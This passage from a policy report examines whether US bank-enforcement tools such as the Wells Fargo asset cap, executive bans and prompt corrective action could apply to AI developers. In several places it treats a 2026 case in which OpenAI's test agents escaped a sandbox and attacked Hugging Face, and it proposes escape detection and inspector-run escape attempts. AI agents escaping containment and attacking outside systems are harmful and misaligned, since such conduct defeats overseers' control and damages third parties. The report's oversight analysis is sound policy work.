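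Banks have several reasons to sign. They can negotiate the wording and avoid a public fight that might frighten depositors. They also need the same supervisor's approval for mergers and new branches, so winning one case could hurt them later. In a contested case, the agency makes the final decision and, as Adams's case showed, can overrule the judge who heard the witnesses.

Inspection probably matters more than any of these. Examiners visit most American banks every 12 or 18 months and work at the largest ones year-round. By the time an agency drafts an order, it has usually read the bank's files and discussed the problem with managers, so few facts are left to dispute. Inspection can also provide legal grounds for an order. If examiners give a bank a poor rating for its management, asset quality, earnings or liquidity, and the bank does not correct the problem, the agency can treat that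 failure as an unsafe practice. Most problems never lead to an order. Examiners raise them with the bank's board as "matters requiring attention", which the bank must fix.

The drawback of consent orders is that they leave the limits of the law untested. An agency can get terms that a court might have struck down, without any judge ruling on them. The largest growth cap in American banking, for example, was imposed by consent order and never tested in court.

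### The cap on Wells Fargo

In September 2016 two federal agencies and the Los Angeles City Attorney fined Wells Fargo $185m. They had found that the bank opened roughly 1.5 million accounts without customers' permission between 2011 and 2015, according to WBK's *The Federal Reserve Imposes Limits on a National Bank's Growth*. Employees had opened many of them to meet sales targets. Abuses that came to light later included charging hundreds of thousands of borrowers for car-related insurance products they did not need, according to JD Supra.

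None of this put the bank in financial danger. Wells Fargo earned about $22bn in 2017, so the 2016 fine came to about three days' profit.

The Federal Reserve announced its cap on Wells Fargo's assets on 2 February 2018, Janet Yellen's last business day as chair (Wieczner 2018, *Janet Yellen's Last Act at the Federal Reserve*). Its *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) applied to the parent company, Wells Fargo & Company. The order's central term, quoted in American Banker's *Fed's stinging Wells rebuke puts all banks on notice*, barred any action that would take the company's average total assets above their level at the end of 2017. That level was $1.95 trillion (Kerber 2018, *Fed puts brakes on Wells Fargo when bank needs to step on gas*). The average was calculated over two quarters, so a brief spike in deposits would not break the order.

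Wells Fargo could keep all its customers and make new loans as old ones were repaid, but it couldn't grow. According to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the bank also had to replace four directors, three of them by April. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, reports that every director had to sign the order personally. It also criticizes the Federal Reserve for taking almost a year and a half to act after the scandal broke. Regulators later barred some former executives from banking.

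Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* sets out the conditions for lifting the cap. Within 60 days the bank had to submit plans to improve its board's oversight and its risk controls. It then had to adopt the plans, carry them out and have an outside expert review the results by 30 September 2018. The cap would stay until the Federal Reserve was satisfied with that review. Ending the rest of the order would require a second outside review after the changes had become routine.

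On that timetable the cap could have ended after about eight months. Wells Fargo (2018) said it was confident of satisfying the order, but the cap lasted seven years and four months. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted it on 3 June 2025, after checking the outside reviews and making its own assessment of the bank. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order in March 2026 and said the repair work had taken nearly a decade.

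Nobody knows exactly what the cap cost. Wells Fargo told investors in February 2018 that it would reduce that year's profit by $300m to $400m, but the larger cost came later, as rivals grew. JPMorgan Chase's assets rose from about $2.5 trillion at the end of 2017 to about $4 trillion at the end of 2024, when Wells Fargo had about $1.93 trillion. Wells Fargo earned roughly 1% on its assets in 2024. If it had grown by a quarter without the cap, less than half JPMorgan's rate, and earned the same return on the extra $490bn or so, it would have been making about $5bn a year more by the end, or 27 times the 2016 fine. This is a rough guess, since the extra business might have been less profitable, but investors clearly thought the cap was expensive. ThinkAdvisor's *Wells Fargo's Asset Cap Lifted by Fed* (2025) notes that it had weighed on the bank's valuation throughout, and Bloomberg's *Wells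 Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) reports that the shares surged when it was removed.

So the cap succeeded where fines had failed, because it made the bank's growth depend on fixing its controls, but it worked slowly. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7bn over mishandled car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts. Some of that conduct predated the cap, but it suggests that the bank's problems were more serious than regulators supposed when they wrote the eight-month timetable. The cap also hurt outsiders, and in April 2020 the Federal Reserve loosened it so that the bank could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

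It is also unclear whether the Federal Reserve could have imposed the cap against the bank's will by calling its conduct unsafe or unsound. Wells Fargo consented, so no court had to decide. Clark thought overcharging 400 borrowers was too remote from Gulf Federal's soundness, and he might have said the same about fake accounts at Wells Fargo, where the 2016 fine of $185m was about 0.01% of the bank's assets. The Federal Reserve could have argued that the bank had broken consumer law, or that weak controls at a bank of that size would eventually cost far more than the fine.

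### TD Bank and Boeing

Two other caps from 2024 involved harm that fell mainly on outsiders. In October TD Bank, the US arm of a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. Its weak controls had allowed criminal networks to move hundreds of millions of dollars through its accounts. TD agreed to pay about $3bn in penalties, and the Comptroller capped the combined assets of TD's two US banks.

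In January a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by refusing to let Boeing raise MAX production above 38 aircraft a month.

| | Wells Fargo | TD Bank | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency capped | Total assets of the whole company | Combined assets of two US banks | Monthly production of one type of aircraft |
| Level | $1.95 trillion | About $434bn | 38 a month |
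| What the firm had to fix | Board oversight and risk controls | Controls against money laundering | Manufacturing quality |
| Agency's source of power | Consent order | Consent order | Licence to manufacture |
| Change in the cap | Lifted in June 2025 | Comptroller can cut it by up to 7% if TD misses deadlines | Raised to 42 in October 2025 |

The legal basis for acting against TD was much firmer than any argument that the bank was financially unsound. Section 1818(s) requires every bank to have procedures for complying with the federal rules on recording and reporting money transactions, and examiners must review those procedures at every examination. If a bank lacks them, or fails to correct a problem that the agency has already reported to it, the agency "shall" issue a cease-and-desist order. It doesn't have to show that the failure threatens the bank's finances, because Congress wrote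 a rule for harm to outsiders instead of stretching the idea of an unsafe practice to cover it.

The FAA could cap Boeing's production without a cease-and-desist order because Boeing builds aircraft under an FAA certificate and cannot simply ignore the agency. For much of 2024 Boeing was making fewer than the 38 MAX aircraft a month the cap allowed, so the limit barely constrained it at first. The cap mainly removed the incentive to speed up before the quality problems were fixed. It also suited the danger, since every aircraft from a badly run production line adds to the risk. An asset cap is much less suited to a bank that opens fake accounts, because Wells Fargo could in principle have kept cheating customers without growing.

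### Whether enforcement changes banks

Statistical studies find that enforcement actions change how banks behave. *Formal Enforcement Actions and Bank Behavior* (Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas, 2017) examined formal actions against American banks from 2000 to 2010. After actions over basic financial soundness, risky assets and loans on which borrowers had stopped paying made up a smaller share of banks' holdings. The banks became safer mainly by taking less risk, since their capital, which cushions them against losses, did not rise.

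Such studies must account for how supervisors choose which banks to punish. A bank in trouble may cut its lending whether or not it receives an order, and a very bad year tends to be followed by a better one. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) partly avoids this problem by comparing similar banks that face different levels of scrutiny. Supervisors pay extra attention to the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so a bank can receive less scrutiny than a similar one elsewhere because its district has larger banks. The more closely watched banks made less risky loans and had steadier earnings, without growing more slowly or earning less. This is evidence for inspection more than for orders, though the two are hard to separate in banking.

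Enforcement also harms people outside the bank. Danisewicz, McGowan, Onali and Schaeck, in *The Real Effects of Banking Supervision* (2018), found that actions against banks were followed by temporarily higher unemployment and slower income growth where those banks operated. The effects were larger where there were fewer other banks. This harm may be justified, since a bank failure would be worse, but it gives supervisors a reason to hesitate.

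These studies don't show how well a growth cap would work on an AI developer. Most of the banks sampled were small, and the outcomes measured were financial ratios that banks report every quarter. There is no similar data series on how often a developer's agents escape.

### Charging an AI developer

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 would fit Horne's definition quite well if the definition also covered risks to people outside the firm. A notice of charges could have cited the tests run without safeguards in a sandbox that leaked, the run that staff let continue after an alert, the restart two days after the Artifactory takeover, and the failure to understand what the agents' message board meant.

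OpenAI would probably answer that there are no generally accepted standards for prudent AI development, and that other laboratories have the same trouble with their agents. Those arguments would not necessarily protect a bank. Curry held that supervisors may act against a new practice before issuing guidance on it, if it violates more general standards. The 2026 rule also lets agencies find that a widespread practice is imprudent. An AI supervisor could start with general standards too, such as not restarting a test until the developer knows how the agents got out of the last one. But because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the supervisor would often be writing a standard and applying it in the same case, which is harder to defend than holding one imprudent bank to the practices of thousands of others.

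How probable the harm must be would also matter a great deal. Suppose each run of a test carries a 2% chance of a serious escape. A developer that runs it 50 times has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% chance of at least one escape, so continuing the practice is likely to cause harm even under the 2026 wording. But a single large training run with a 2% chance of disaster would not be likely to cause harm, so officials could not act under that wording, though they could under Horne's, which covers possible consequences. Horne's wording seems clearly better for AI, because so much of the risk comes from unlikely but very large events.

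Importing the test of harm to a bank's finances would be even worse, because an attack on outsiders can cost the developer very little. Even if OpenAI had to pay for $1bn of damage, the bill would be about 1% of the cash it held in September, so the practice behind the attack might not count as unsafe under the 2026 definition. The money-laundering provision is a better template. A legislature could require developers to have procedures for containing models, detecting escapes and stopping runs. It could also require inspectors to test those procedures regularly, and require the agency to issue an order when a developer has not corrected a reported failure. Developers could easily come to focus on producing good paperwork, so inspectors would need to attempt escapes themselves as well as read the procedures.

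A temporary order would need similar changes. Its trigger would have to be likely harm to the public, instead of to depositors, before a hearing could finish. The provision on incomplete records could carry over almost unchanged. If a developer could not produce logs showing what its agents had done, the supervisor could order it to stop running the agents until the logs were complete.

### What to cap

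A bank's total assets are convenient to cap because banks already report them under common accounting rules. For an AI developer, a regulator could cap at least three different quantities.

Training compute, the amount of computation used to train models, is the obvious quantity to cap if the worry is about more capable models. But a fixed compute limit loosens as training methods improve, whereas inflation and economic growth make a fixed dollar limit, such as a bank's asset cap, stricter every year. If the computation needed for a given result halved each year, a compute cap that lasted seven years, as Wells Fargo's asset cap did, would by the end allow training equivalent to 128 times the original limit. A compute cap would also have done little in July, because the prototype behind the attack was about the same scale as a model already on sale.

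Limiting the number of users would reduce harm from misuse of a product and give managers a strong reason to fix their controls. The Hugging Face attack, though, came from internal tests and did not involve customers.

Internal agents are most closely tied to what went wrong. A supervisor could limit how many agents able to execute code or reach a network a developer runs at once, and raise the limit as the developer shows that its controls work. The developer could easily manipulate the count, because one agent can start others or do the work of ten, so the limit should probably apply to the computing power the agents use. California's proposed cap on self-improving AI would also limit what a developer does internally.

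The choice also affects whether the developer survives. Wells Fargo could operate under its cap for seven years because it made a large profit in most of them. OpenAI forecasts $105bn in revenue and $40bn in cash burn for 2027, which implies spending of about $145bn. If a cap on users held revenue at the $35bn expected for 2026 and spending went ahead as planned, OpenAI would burn about $110bn in a year, more than the cash it had in September. It would have to cut spending drastically or find new investors. Some of those cuts might be welcome, but OpenAI might also cut safety staff before other staff.

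With so much at stake, the developer would also be far more likely than a bank to fight the order in court. An agency that had never inspected the developer would have to prove the facts from the developer's own records. A cap on internal agents would not restrict sales to existing customers, so it would be safer for the developer's finances and easier for the developer to accept.

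## Removing executives and barring them from the industry

A growth cap hurts everyone with a stake in a company, including staff and customers who did nothing wrong. Bank supervisors can instead remove the people responsible from their jobs and bar them from banking. The process is slow when the person fights it. The best-known recent attempt to ban a bank executive who contested the ban took almost five years and failed.

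### The three-part test

To remove a bank executive or bar them from the industry under 12 U.S.C. § 1818(e), a supervisor must prove misconduct, culpability, and either a harmful effect or personal gain. Each of the three can be met in any one of several ways. The supervisor only has to show that its version of the facts is more likely than not true.

To see how the test might work at an AI developer, suppose a head of research learns from her monitoring team that agents in an evaluation have reached the internet. A product launch is two weeks away, so she orders the evaluation to continue, and the agents break into a hospital's network.

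| Part of the test | What the supervisor must show | The head of research |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | The person broke a law, a final order or a written agreement with the agency, took part in an unsafe or unsound practice, or breached a duty to the firm | Probably met, and certainly if a law requires developers to act on such warnings |
| Effect | The firm has suffered loss or other damage, or probably will; or depositors' interests have been or could be harmed; or the person gained | Met if the developer has to pay for the damage |
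| Culpability | The person was dishonest, or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the firm's safety or soundness | Met if she understood the warning, but not if she honestly took it for a false alarm |

The effect requirement is easier to satisfy than it looks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) applied it to Claudia Russ Anderson, a senior risk officer at Wells Fargo during the fake-accounts scandal. In the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), Acting Comptroller Michael Hsu counted the more than $3bn in fines and settlements that the bank paid over harm to customers as a loss to the bank. He did not have to work out Anderson's share, and it was no defence that other people were more to blame. On that reasoning, a single $1m fine on an AI developer would also count as a loss.

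But an escape that happened to hurt nobody might not lead to a fine. The wording on depositors is a better model for such near misses, because it covers interests that "could be" harmed. Congress has already adapted the test once, for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. That law, in the text published by govinfo, repeats the test almost word for word but drops the ground about depositors, since those companies have none. An AI law should keep that ground but replace depositors with the public.

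Personal gain would be hard to prove. Hsu rejected the argument that Anderson's misconduct had raised her pay, because nobody had shown that the improper part of the bank's sales model made it more profitable. The head of research might own shares that would gain value from a successful launch, but a supervisor would have to trace some of that gain to her decision about the test.

Most real cases would probably fail to meet the culpability requirement. The FDIC's *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions* (2022), a manual for its staff, describes wilful disregard as deliberate misconduct by someone who knows that the risks are abnormal, and continuing disregard as repeated or prolonged misconduct despite obvious risks. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the staff who let the ExploitGym run continue, or the leaders who later restarted testing, knew how dangerous their decisions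 were.

Not knowing about misconduct does not always excuse an executive. Hsu held that Anderson should have known about the fake accounts even if she did not, because OCC examiners and an outside consultant had both warned her that the bank's controls were weak. The FDIC also tells its staff to consider whether a person ignored warnings from auditors or regulators. An AI supervisor that inspected developers and put its concerns in writing would make it much harder for executives to plead ignorance later.

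Under section 1818(e)(2), a supervisor can remove a bank officer who knew that someone at the bank had committed a specified money-laundering offence. The supervisor does not have to prove the harmful effect or culpability that removal usually requires, but it must consider whether the officer took appropriate action to stop the offence. A similar rule for AI could cover any executive who knew that agents had escaped and did nothing.

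### Suspension and the industry-wide ban

Once a supervisor has served notice that it intends to remove someone, it can suspend that person immediately if it finds this necessary to protect the bank or its depositors. Like a temporary cease-and-desist order, the suspension takes effect as soon as the supervisor serves it and lasts until the case ends, unless a court lifts it. The FDIC reserves this power for extreme cases, such as an immediate threat to a bank. A related power lets supervisors suspend people charged with crimes of dishonesty, and the Supreme Court upheld its use in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988).

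Suspension is the only part of the removal power fast enough for an emergency, but it doesn't stop work the executive has already started. A supervisor who suspended the head of research during a test would also need to order the test stopped. The suspension would add most to that order when one person was likely to delete logs or overrule the staff trying to comply.

A final order normally bars the person from every insured bank, credit union and banking regulator, unless the agency that issued it and the regulator of the new employer both consent in writing. Knowingly breaking the ban is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. Resigning first doesn't prevent a case, because the agency can still bring one for six years after the person leaves.

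An industry-wide ban works in banking because the law can list the institutions it covers. Nobody licenses AI developers, so a legislature would have to define the industry. If the ban covered only companies that train models with more than a certain amount of computing power, a barred executive could join a smaller laboratory and help it grow to that threshold.

### The Wells Fargo executives

The OCC pursued eleven Wells Fargo executives over the fake accounts. John Stumpf, the chief executive, accepted a ban and a $17.5m penalty in January 2020, more than three years after he resigned. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank, contested the charges against her until 2023, when she accepted a ban and a $17m penalty. She also pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation. The OCC (2020) announced one other ban, which the retail bank's finance officer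 also accepted.

Anderson and two auditors, David Julian and Paul McLinko, fought to the end. Only Anderson faced a ban.

| | What the OCC first sought | What Hsu ordered in January 2025 | How the case ended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson | Ban and $5m | Ban and $10m | No ban, no penalty |
| Julian | $2m | $7m | $100,000 |
| McLinko | $500,000 | $1.5m | $50,000 |

The three faced $18.5m in penalties and paid less than 1% of that. *Pair of Wells Fargo auditors reaches settlement with regulator over phony sales* (regreport.info, 2025) gives the figures for the auditors, who settled in April.

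The OCC charged Anderson in January 2020. The hearing began in September 2021 and took 38 days, with more than 3,000 exhibits. The judge recommended a ban in December 2022, after which the executives filed over 6,000 pages of objections. Hsu issued his decision just under five years after the charges. OpenAI had not released GPT-3 when the case began, and by the time Hsu ruled it was selling models that could reason through difficult mathematics.

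Anderson went to the appeals court the next day. The OCC was still defending the ban in July 2025 (Jarvis, *OCC Defends Ex-Wells Fargo Exec's $10M Fake Accounts Fine*, 2025). It gave up in October, before the court had set a date for argument. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2025) sets Hsu's decision aside. Anderson admitted nothing, and she can work at a bank again if she obeys the law and shows the bank's chief executive a copy of the order.

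Nobody outside the agency knows exactly why it settled. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* gives the best account and quotes both sides. Anderson's lawyers say the case never had merit. Christopher McNeil, the judge who heard it, guessed that the OCC did not expect the appeals courts to support it. He had some reason to, since the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people whom the Securities and Exchange Commission accuses of fraud are entitled to a jury before they pay a penalty. That ruling concerned fines, not bans, but the OCC had sought both in one case and dropped both. The OCC also got a new head in July of the year it settled.

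Money also mattered, because Wells Fargo's insurance paid for the defence of Anderson and the auditors. American Banker puts the cost at many tens of millions of dollars and possibly over $100m. A failing bank could hardly have funded such a defence for its former staff, but a rich AI developer could.

All eleven executives had left Wells Fargo by the time the OCC acted, so it had less need to hurry and never used its removal power to force anyone out. A case about one decision to override one warning should be much simpler than a case about years of sales pressure at a huge bank. But on the ordinary timetable, a contested removal would still take at least two months, like a contested cease-and-desist order.

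### Deliberate misconduct at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bars individuals under a simpler rule, 10 CFR 50.5. The rule prohibits anyone who works for a nuclear licensee, including contractors, from deliberate misconduct that puts the licensee in breach of NRC requirements, or would have if it had gone undetected. It also prohibits them from giving the NRC information they know is materially false or incomplete. The NRC doesn't have to show harm or personal gain.

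Misconduct is deliberate if the person knew that the act would violate an NRC requirement or the employer's own procedures. This definition would fit the head of research's case well. If her company's safety policy required staff to stop a test after such an alert, and the law required the company to follow its policy, she could not defend herself by saying she had never read the law.

The rule's weakness is that it requires actual knowledge. In January 2006 NRC staff barred David Geisen, an engineering manager at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, from nuclear work for five years, effective immediately. They accused him of helping to mislead the agency in 2001 about how thoroughly the plant had inspected its reactor. A jury convicted Geisen of related crimes in 2007, but in 2009 the NRC's own licensing board lifted the ban because the staff had not proved that he knew the statements were false.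 The jury was allowed to convict him if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth, which the NRC's rule does not cover.

Geisen had by then been out of the industry for over three and a half years under an order the board found unjustified. Anderson's case had the opposite problem, because the ban came so late that it hardly mattered. A legislature writing an AI law would have to decide which mistake is worse. For an executive who may cause a catastrophe next week, an immediate order looks better, provided the hearing follows within weeks instead of years.

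### Whether removal makes a developer safer

Removing an executive makes a firm much safer only if the danger comes from particular people, officials can replace them, and their successors will act differently. If officials think each condition is 70% likely to hold, given the ones before it, they should expect removal to work about 34% of the time (0.7³). Removal might still be worth trying, and the threat of it may deter other executives, but it is a poor main defence against a serious danger.

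It is often hard to say who is to blame for the danger. Different OpenAI staff made the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack, and removing any one of them would have left the others in place. The chief executive may well shape all these decisions by setting budgets and deadlines, but that is much harder to prove than a decision to ignore a warning.

OpenAI's history shows how difficult it can be to replace an executive. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company, and investors had no vote. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors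 who had dismissed him left the board.

A banking-style ban on Sam Altman might have lasted longer than the OpenAI board's decision to dismiss him, because it would have kept him from moving to Microsoft's AI laboratory. His staff could still have left, though, and OpenAI would have been worth little without them. The board also never explained its reasons in detail, whereas a supervisor has to publish specific charges or at least serve them on the executive. The episode is weaker evidence on whether removing executives improves safety, because a law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about safety.

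Some boards can't permanently dismiss a founder. Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta but controls around 60% of the votes, so he could replace any directors who turned against him. Banking law addresses this problem by prohibiting a barred person from voting for a bank's directors. Without that rule, a founder could obey a ban and still choose a successor. If the same rule applied to Meta and Zuckerberg were barred, the holders of the other 40% of the votes would choose the directors.

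Even if officials succeed in replacing an executive, the company may change little. Stumpf's successor at Wells Fargo, Tim Sloan, had spent decades at the bank, and he resigned in 2019 with the asset cap still in place. Charles Scharf, an outsider, took over that October, and it took him more than five years to get the cap lifted. A new head of an AI developer would face the same investors, rivals and need for cash as the old one. When officials pushed out the head of General Motors in 2009, the government was also funding the company, and officials could keep pressing his successor. With a solvent developer, officials would need a continuing order on the firm as well as a ban on the individual.

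### Routes that already exist

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, can ask a court to bar someone who has committed securities fraud from serving as an officer or director of a public company. It can move fast. On 27 September 2018 it sued Elon Musk over his claim to have secured funding to take Tesla private, and asked for such a bar. Two days later he agreed to step down as Tesla's chairman for three years, though he remained chief executive.

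An officer bar applies only to public companies. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, accepted a ten-year bar in March 2018 and gave up her voting control. Theranos was private, so she remained its chief executive until prosecutors charged her that June. In late 2026 a bar would have kept someone from running Anthropic, which had listed its shares, but not OpenAI, which was private.

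The SEC also protects investors rather than the public. An AI executive could face a bar for lying to investors that the company's containment was sound, but not for running the test after honestly disclosing the risk.

State attorneys general have a different route, because they oversee charities. California's attorney general can ask a court to remove a charity's director for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty. These cases can also be slow. New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association and its leader, Wayne LaPierre, in August 2020. In July 2024, six months after he had resigned, a judge barred him from paid office there for ten years. OpenAI is the only leading AI developer controlled by a charity.

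In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI turning its business into a more conventional for-profit company, in return for a set of undertakings. The non-profit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the non-profit can require the company to reduce risks, if necessary by halting the release of a model. OpenAI also promised to tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

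OpenAI did not need the government's money, but it accepted these terms because it wanted something else. The undertakings do not let either attorney general dismiss an executive. The non-profit appoints the directors who make that decision, and most of the non-profit's own directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed. The committee's strongest explicit power covers releases, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal test. The committee's general power to require safety measures might extend to such tests, but it would have to learn of the danger in time.

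## Prompt corrective action: restrictions tied to measurements

Prompt corrective action ties restrictions on a bank to its capital, and the supervisor must impose many of them. The OCC spent almost five years trying to ban Anderson and failed, but once a bank's capital has fallen far enough, a supervisor can make the bank dismiss an executive without proving that she did anything wrong. The executive then has ten days to ask for her job back, and she must prove that keeping her would materially strengthen the bank's ability to rebuild its capital.

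### Why Congress replaced discretion with duty

In the 1980s supervisors had the power to close failing thrifts but often delayed using it. Many thrifts had made 30-year home loans at low fixed rates. When interest rates rose, they had to pay depositors more than the loans earned. Closing a thrift meant paying off its depositors, and the insurance fund did not have enough money to do that at every failing thrift. So officials lowered capital requirements, allowed generous accounting and hoped that the thrifts would recover.

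The owners of insolvent thrifts benefited when regulators waited to act. Suppose a thrift owes $50m more than it owns. If it makes a risky investment and loses another $30m, the owners are no worse off, because their shares were already worthless and the insurance fund pays the depositors. If the investment gains $80m, the owners end up with $30m. The owners of the most deeply insolvent thrifts therefore had the strongest reason to gamble.

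Politicians sometimes pressed for delay too. In 1987 five US senators met regulators about Lincoln Savings, a California thrift whose owner, Charles Keating, had raised money for them. That year, examiners in San Francisco recommended that the government seize the thrift. Their superiors in Washington took over the case but did not seize it until April 1989. The failure cost the public roughly $3bn.

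The whole crisis cost the deposit insurance funds more than $125bn, according to *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Supervisors of ordinary banks had not done much better than thrift supervisors. In 1991 GAO examined 72 cases for *Bank Supervision* and concluded that officials should have acted more forcefully in 37. The officials had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with managers, even those who knew about a problem and had not fixed it. When officials did use their toughest powers, the banks usually improved.

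Congress created prompt corrective action that December. The law still leaves supervisors some choices, but a supervisor who wants to keep a nearly insolvent bank open must justify the delay in writing. If a bank's failure costs the insurance fund more than $50m, the supervising agency's inspector general must also report on how the agency supervised the bank.

### Five levels of capital

A bank's capital, roughly what it owns minus what it owes, absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* sets out five capital categories and requires the banking agencies to set the ratios that define them. The ratios below, from the eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories*, applied to national banks in July 2026.

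| Category | Total risk-based ratio | Tier 1 risk-based ratio | Common equity tier 1 ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
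| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Not used | Not used | Not used; tangible equity is 2% of total assets or less |

The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The three risk-based ratios divide capital by assets weighted for risk, so that an ordinary business loan counts in full and a US government bond counts as zero. These three ratios differ in what they count as capital. The strictest, common equity tier 1, counts mainly ordinary shares and retained profits. A bank must pass all four tests to be classed as well or adequately capitalised. The largest banks face an additional leverage test.

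### One bank on the way down

An imaginary bank has $1bn of assets and $60m of capital, all of it tangible common equity. Its property loans start to go bad, and each loss reduces its assets and its capital by the same amount. For simplicity, the example assumes that the leverage ratio is always the first test the bank fails.

| Date | Losses so far | Capital | Capital as a share of assets | Category |
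|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | None | $60m | 6.0% | Well capitalised |
| 31 December | $15m | $45m | 4.6% | Adequately capitalised |
| 31 March | $25m | $35m | 3.6% | Undercapitalised |
| 30 June | $35m | $25m | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| 30 September | $42m | $18m | 1.9% | Critically undercapitalised |

Little changes for the bank in December. It now needs the FDIC's permission to take deposits through brokers. Like every bank, it still may not pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised.

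In March the bank faces its first serious restrictions. It may not grow, open a branch, buy another company or start a new line of business unless it has an approved plan for restoring its capital. It generally has 45 days, until mid-May, to submit one, and the supervisor generally has 60 days to decide. The supervisor can accept the plan only if it rests on realistic assumptions and is likely to work. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets, or about $49m here.

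By the end of June, the supervisor must take at least one more step from a list. It can make the bank sell shares, merge, shrink, stop a risky activity, elect new directors or dismiss executives. The law presumes that the supervisor will require new shares or a merger, restrict dealings with related companies and limit the interest the bank pays on deposits. Senior executives can't receive a bonus or a raise without the supervisor's written approval. A bank also reaches this stage early if it fails to submit an acceptable plan or carry one out.

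The September figures start a 90-day clock. By 29 December the supervisor must put the bank into receivership or, if the FDIC agrees, conservatorship. The supervisor can take a different action only if it documents why that would work better and the FDIC agrees. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the supervisor renews it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average in the quarter that begins 270 days after it reached that level, the supervisor must appoint a receiver. A narrow exception applies to a bank that still has positive net worth, is following its plan and meets several other conditions.

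The idea is to close the bank while it still has $18m of capital, so that the insurance fund loses little or nothing.

### Downgrading a bank for its conduct

A supervisor can also treat a bank as if it were one category lower because of how the bank behaves. To do so, it must give the bank notice and a chance for a hearing, and then find that the bank is in an unsafe or unsound condition or has not corrected a poor examination rating.

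The clause that lets a supervisor downgrade a bank for misconduct is useful, but it has the least effect on a well-capitalised bank that is badly run. The supervisor can reclassify such a bank only as adequately capitalised, and the bank might then lose some brokered deposits. Misconduct can expose a bank to the restrictions on growth only if it is already just adequately capitalised. Under the rules in the eCFR, a supervisor cannot use misconduct, however serious, to move a bank into the critical category, where the duty to close it applies. A solvent AI developer would resemble the well-capitalised bank.

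The clause also says that the supervisor "may" act. In 1991 Congress added a companion section that requires agencies to set standards for operations, management and pay. If a bank misses a standard, the agency can choose whether to ask for a repair plan, but once it asks, it must issue an order if the bank doesn't follow through. The section gave regulators the power to act on conduct, but they made limited use of it, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011).

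### How the rule worked in the financial crisis

For the same 2011 review, GAO followed every bank that failed or fell into one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. It tested which financial measures predicted failure, studied eight banks closely and surveyed 29 specialists.

The results were poor. Of 569 banks that became undercapitalised or worse, 270 failed and 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period. Another 46 dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund. Only 30, about one in twenty, were open and off the regulators' list of problem banks. A further 25 banks failed without ever registering as undercapitalised.

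All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, and the median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. At that median, the imaginary bank's failure would have cost the fund about $265m, even though its books still showed $18m of capital. The real banks' books were wrong because a bank's capital falls only once the bank admits that its loans are worth less than it paid for them. GAO had called capital a lagging indicator in 1991, months before Congress tied the new rule to it.

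Other measures gave earlier warning. In early 2008, bad loans and repossessed property made up 4.5% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.25% at healthy banks. GAO's model, which also used earnings, liquidity and loan concentration, estimated about a 20% chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without triggering the rule, and about 3% for healthy banks.

Supervisors had noticed the problems themselves. More than 80% of the failed banks GAO checked had been on a watch list, typically for about 21 months before they failed. But half of the 60 banks it reviewed that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 had received no other enforcement action until their last 180 days. The measurement that required officials to act came too late, and officials who knew about the problems earlier often waited until they had to act.

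These figures probably make the rule look worse than it is. The rule was tested in the deepest banking crisis since the 1930s, and the sample leaves out banks that held extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, a practice FDIC officials called common. FDIC staff also said the 90-day warning gave them time to find buyers for failing banks. Even so, after adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the rule reduced losses by only 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

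GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers that would force them to act earlier. The regulators generally agreed, but fifteen years later the ratios in the regulation still measure only capital.

### Silicon Valley Bank

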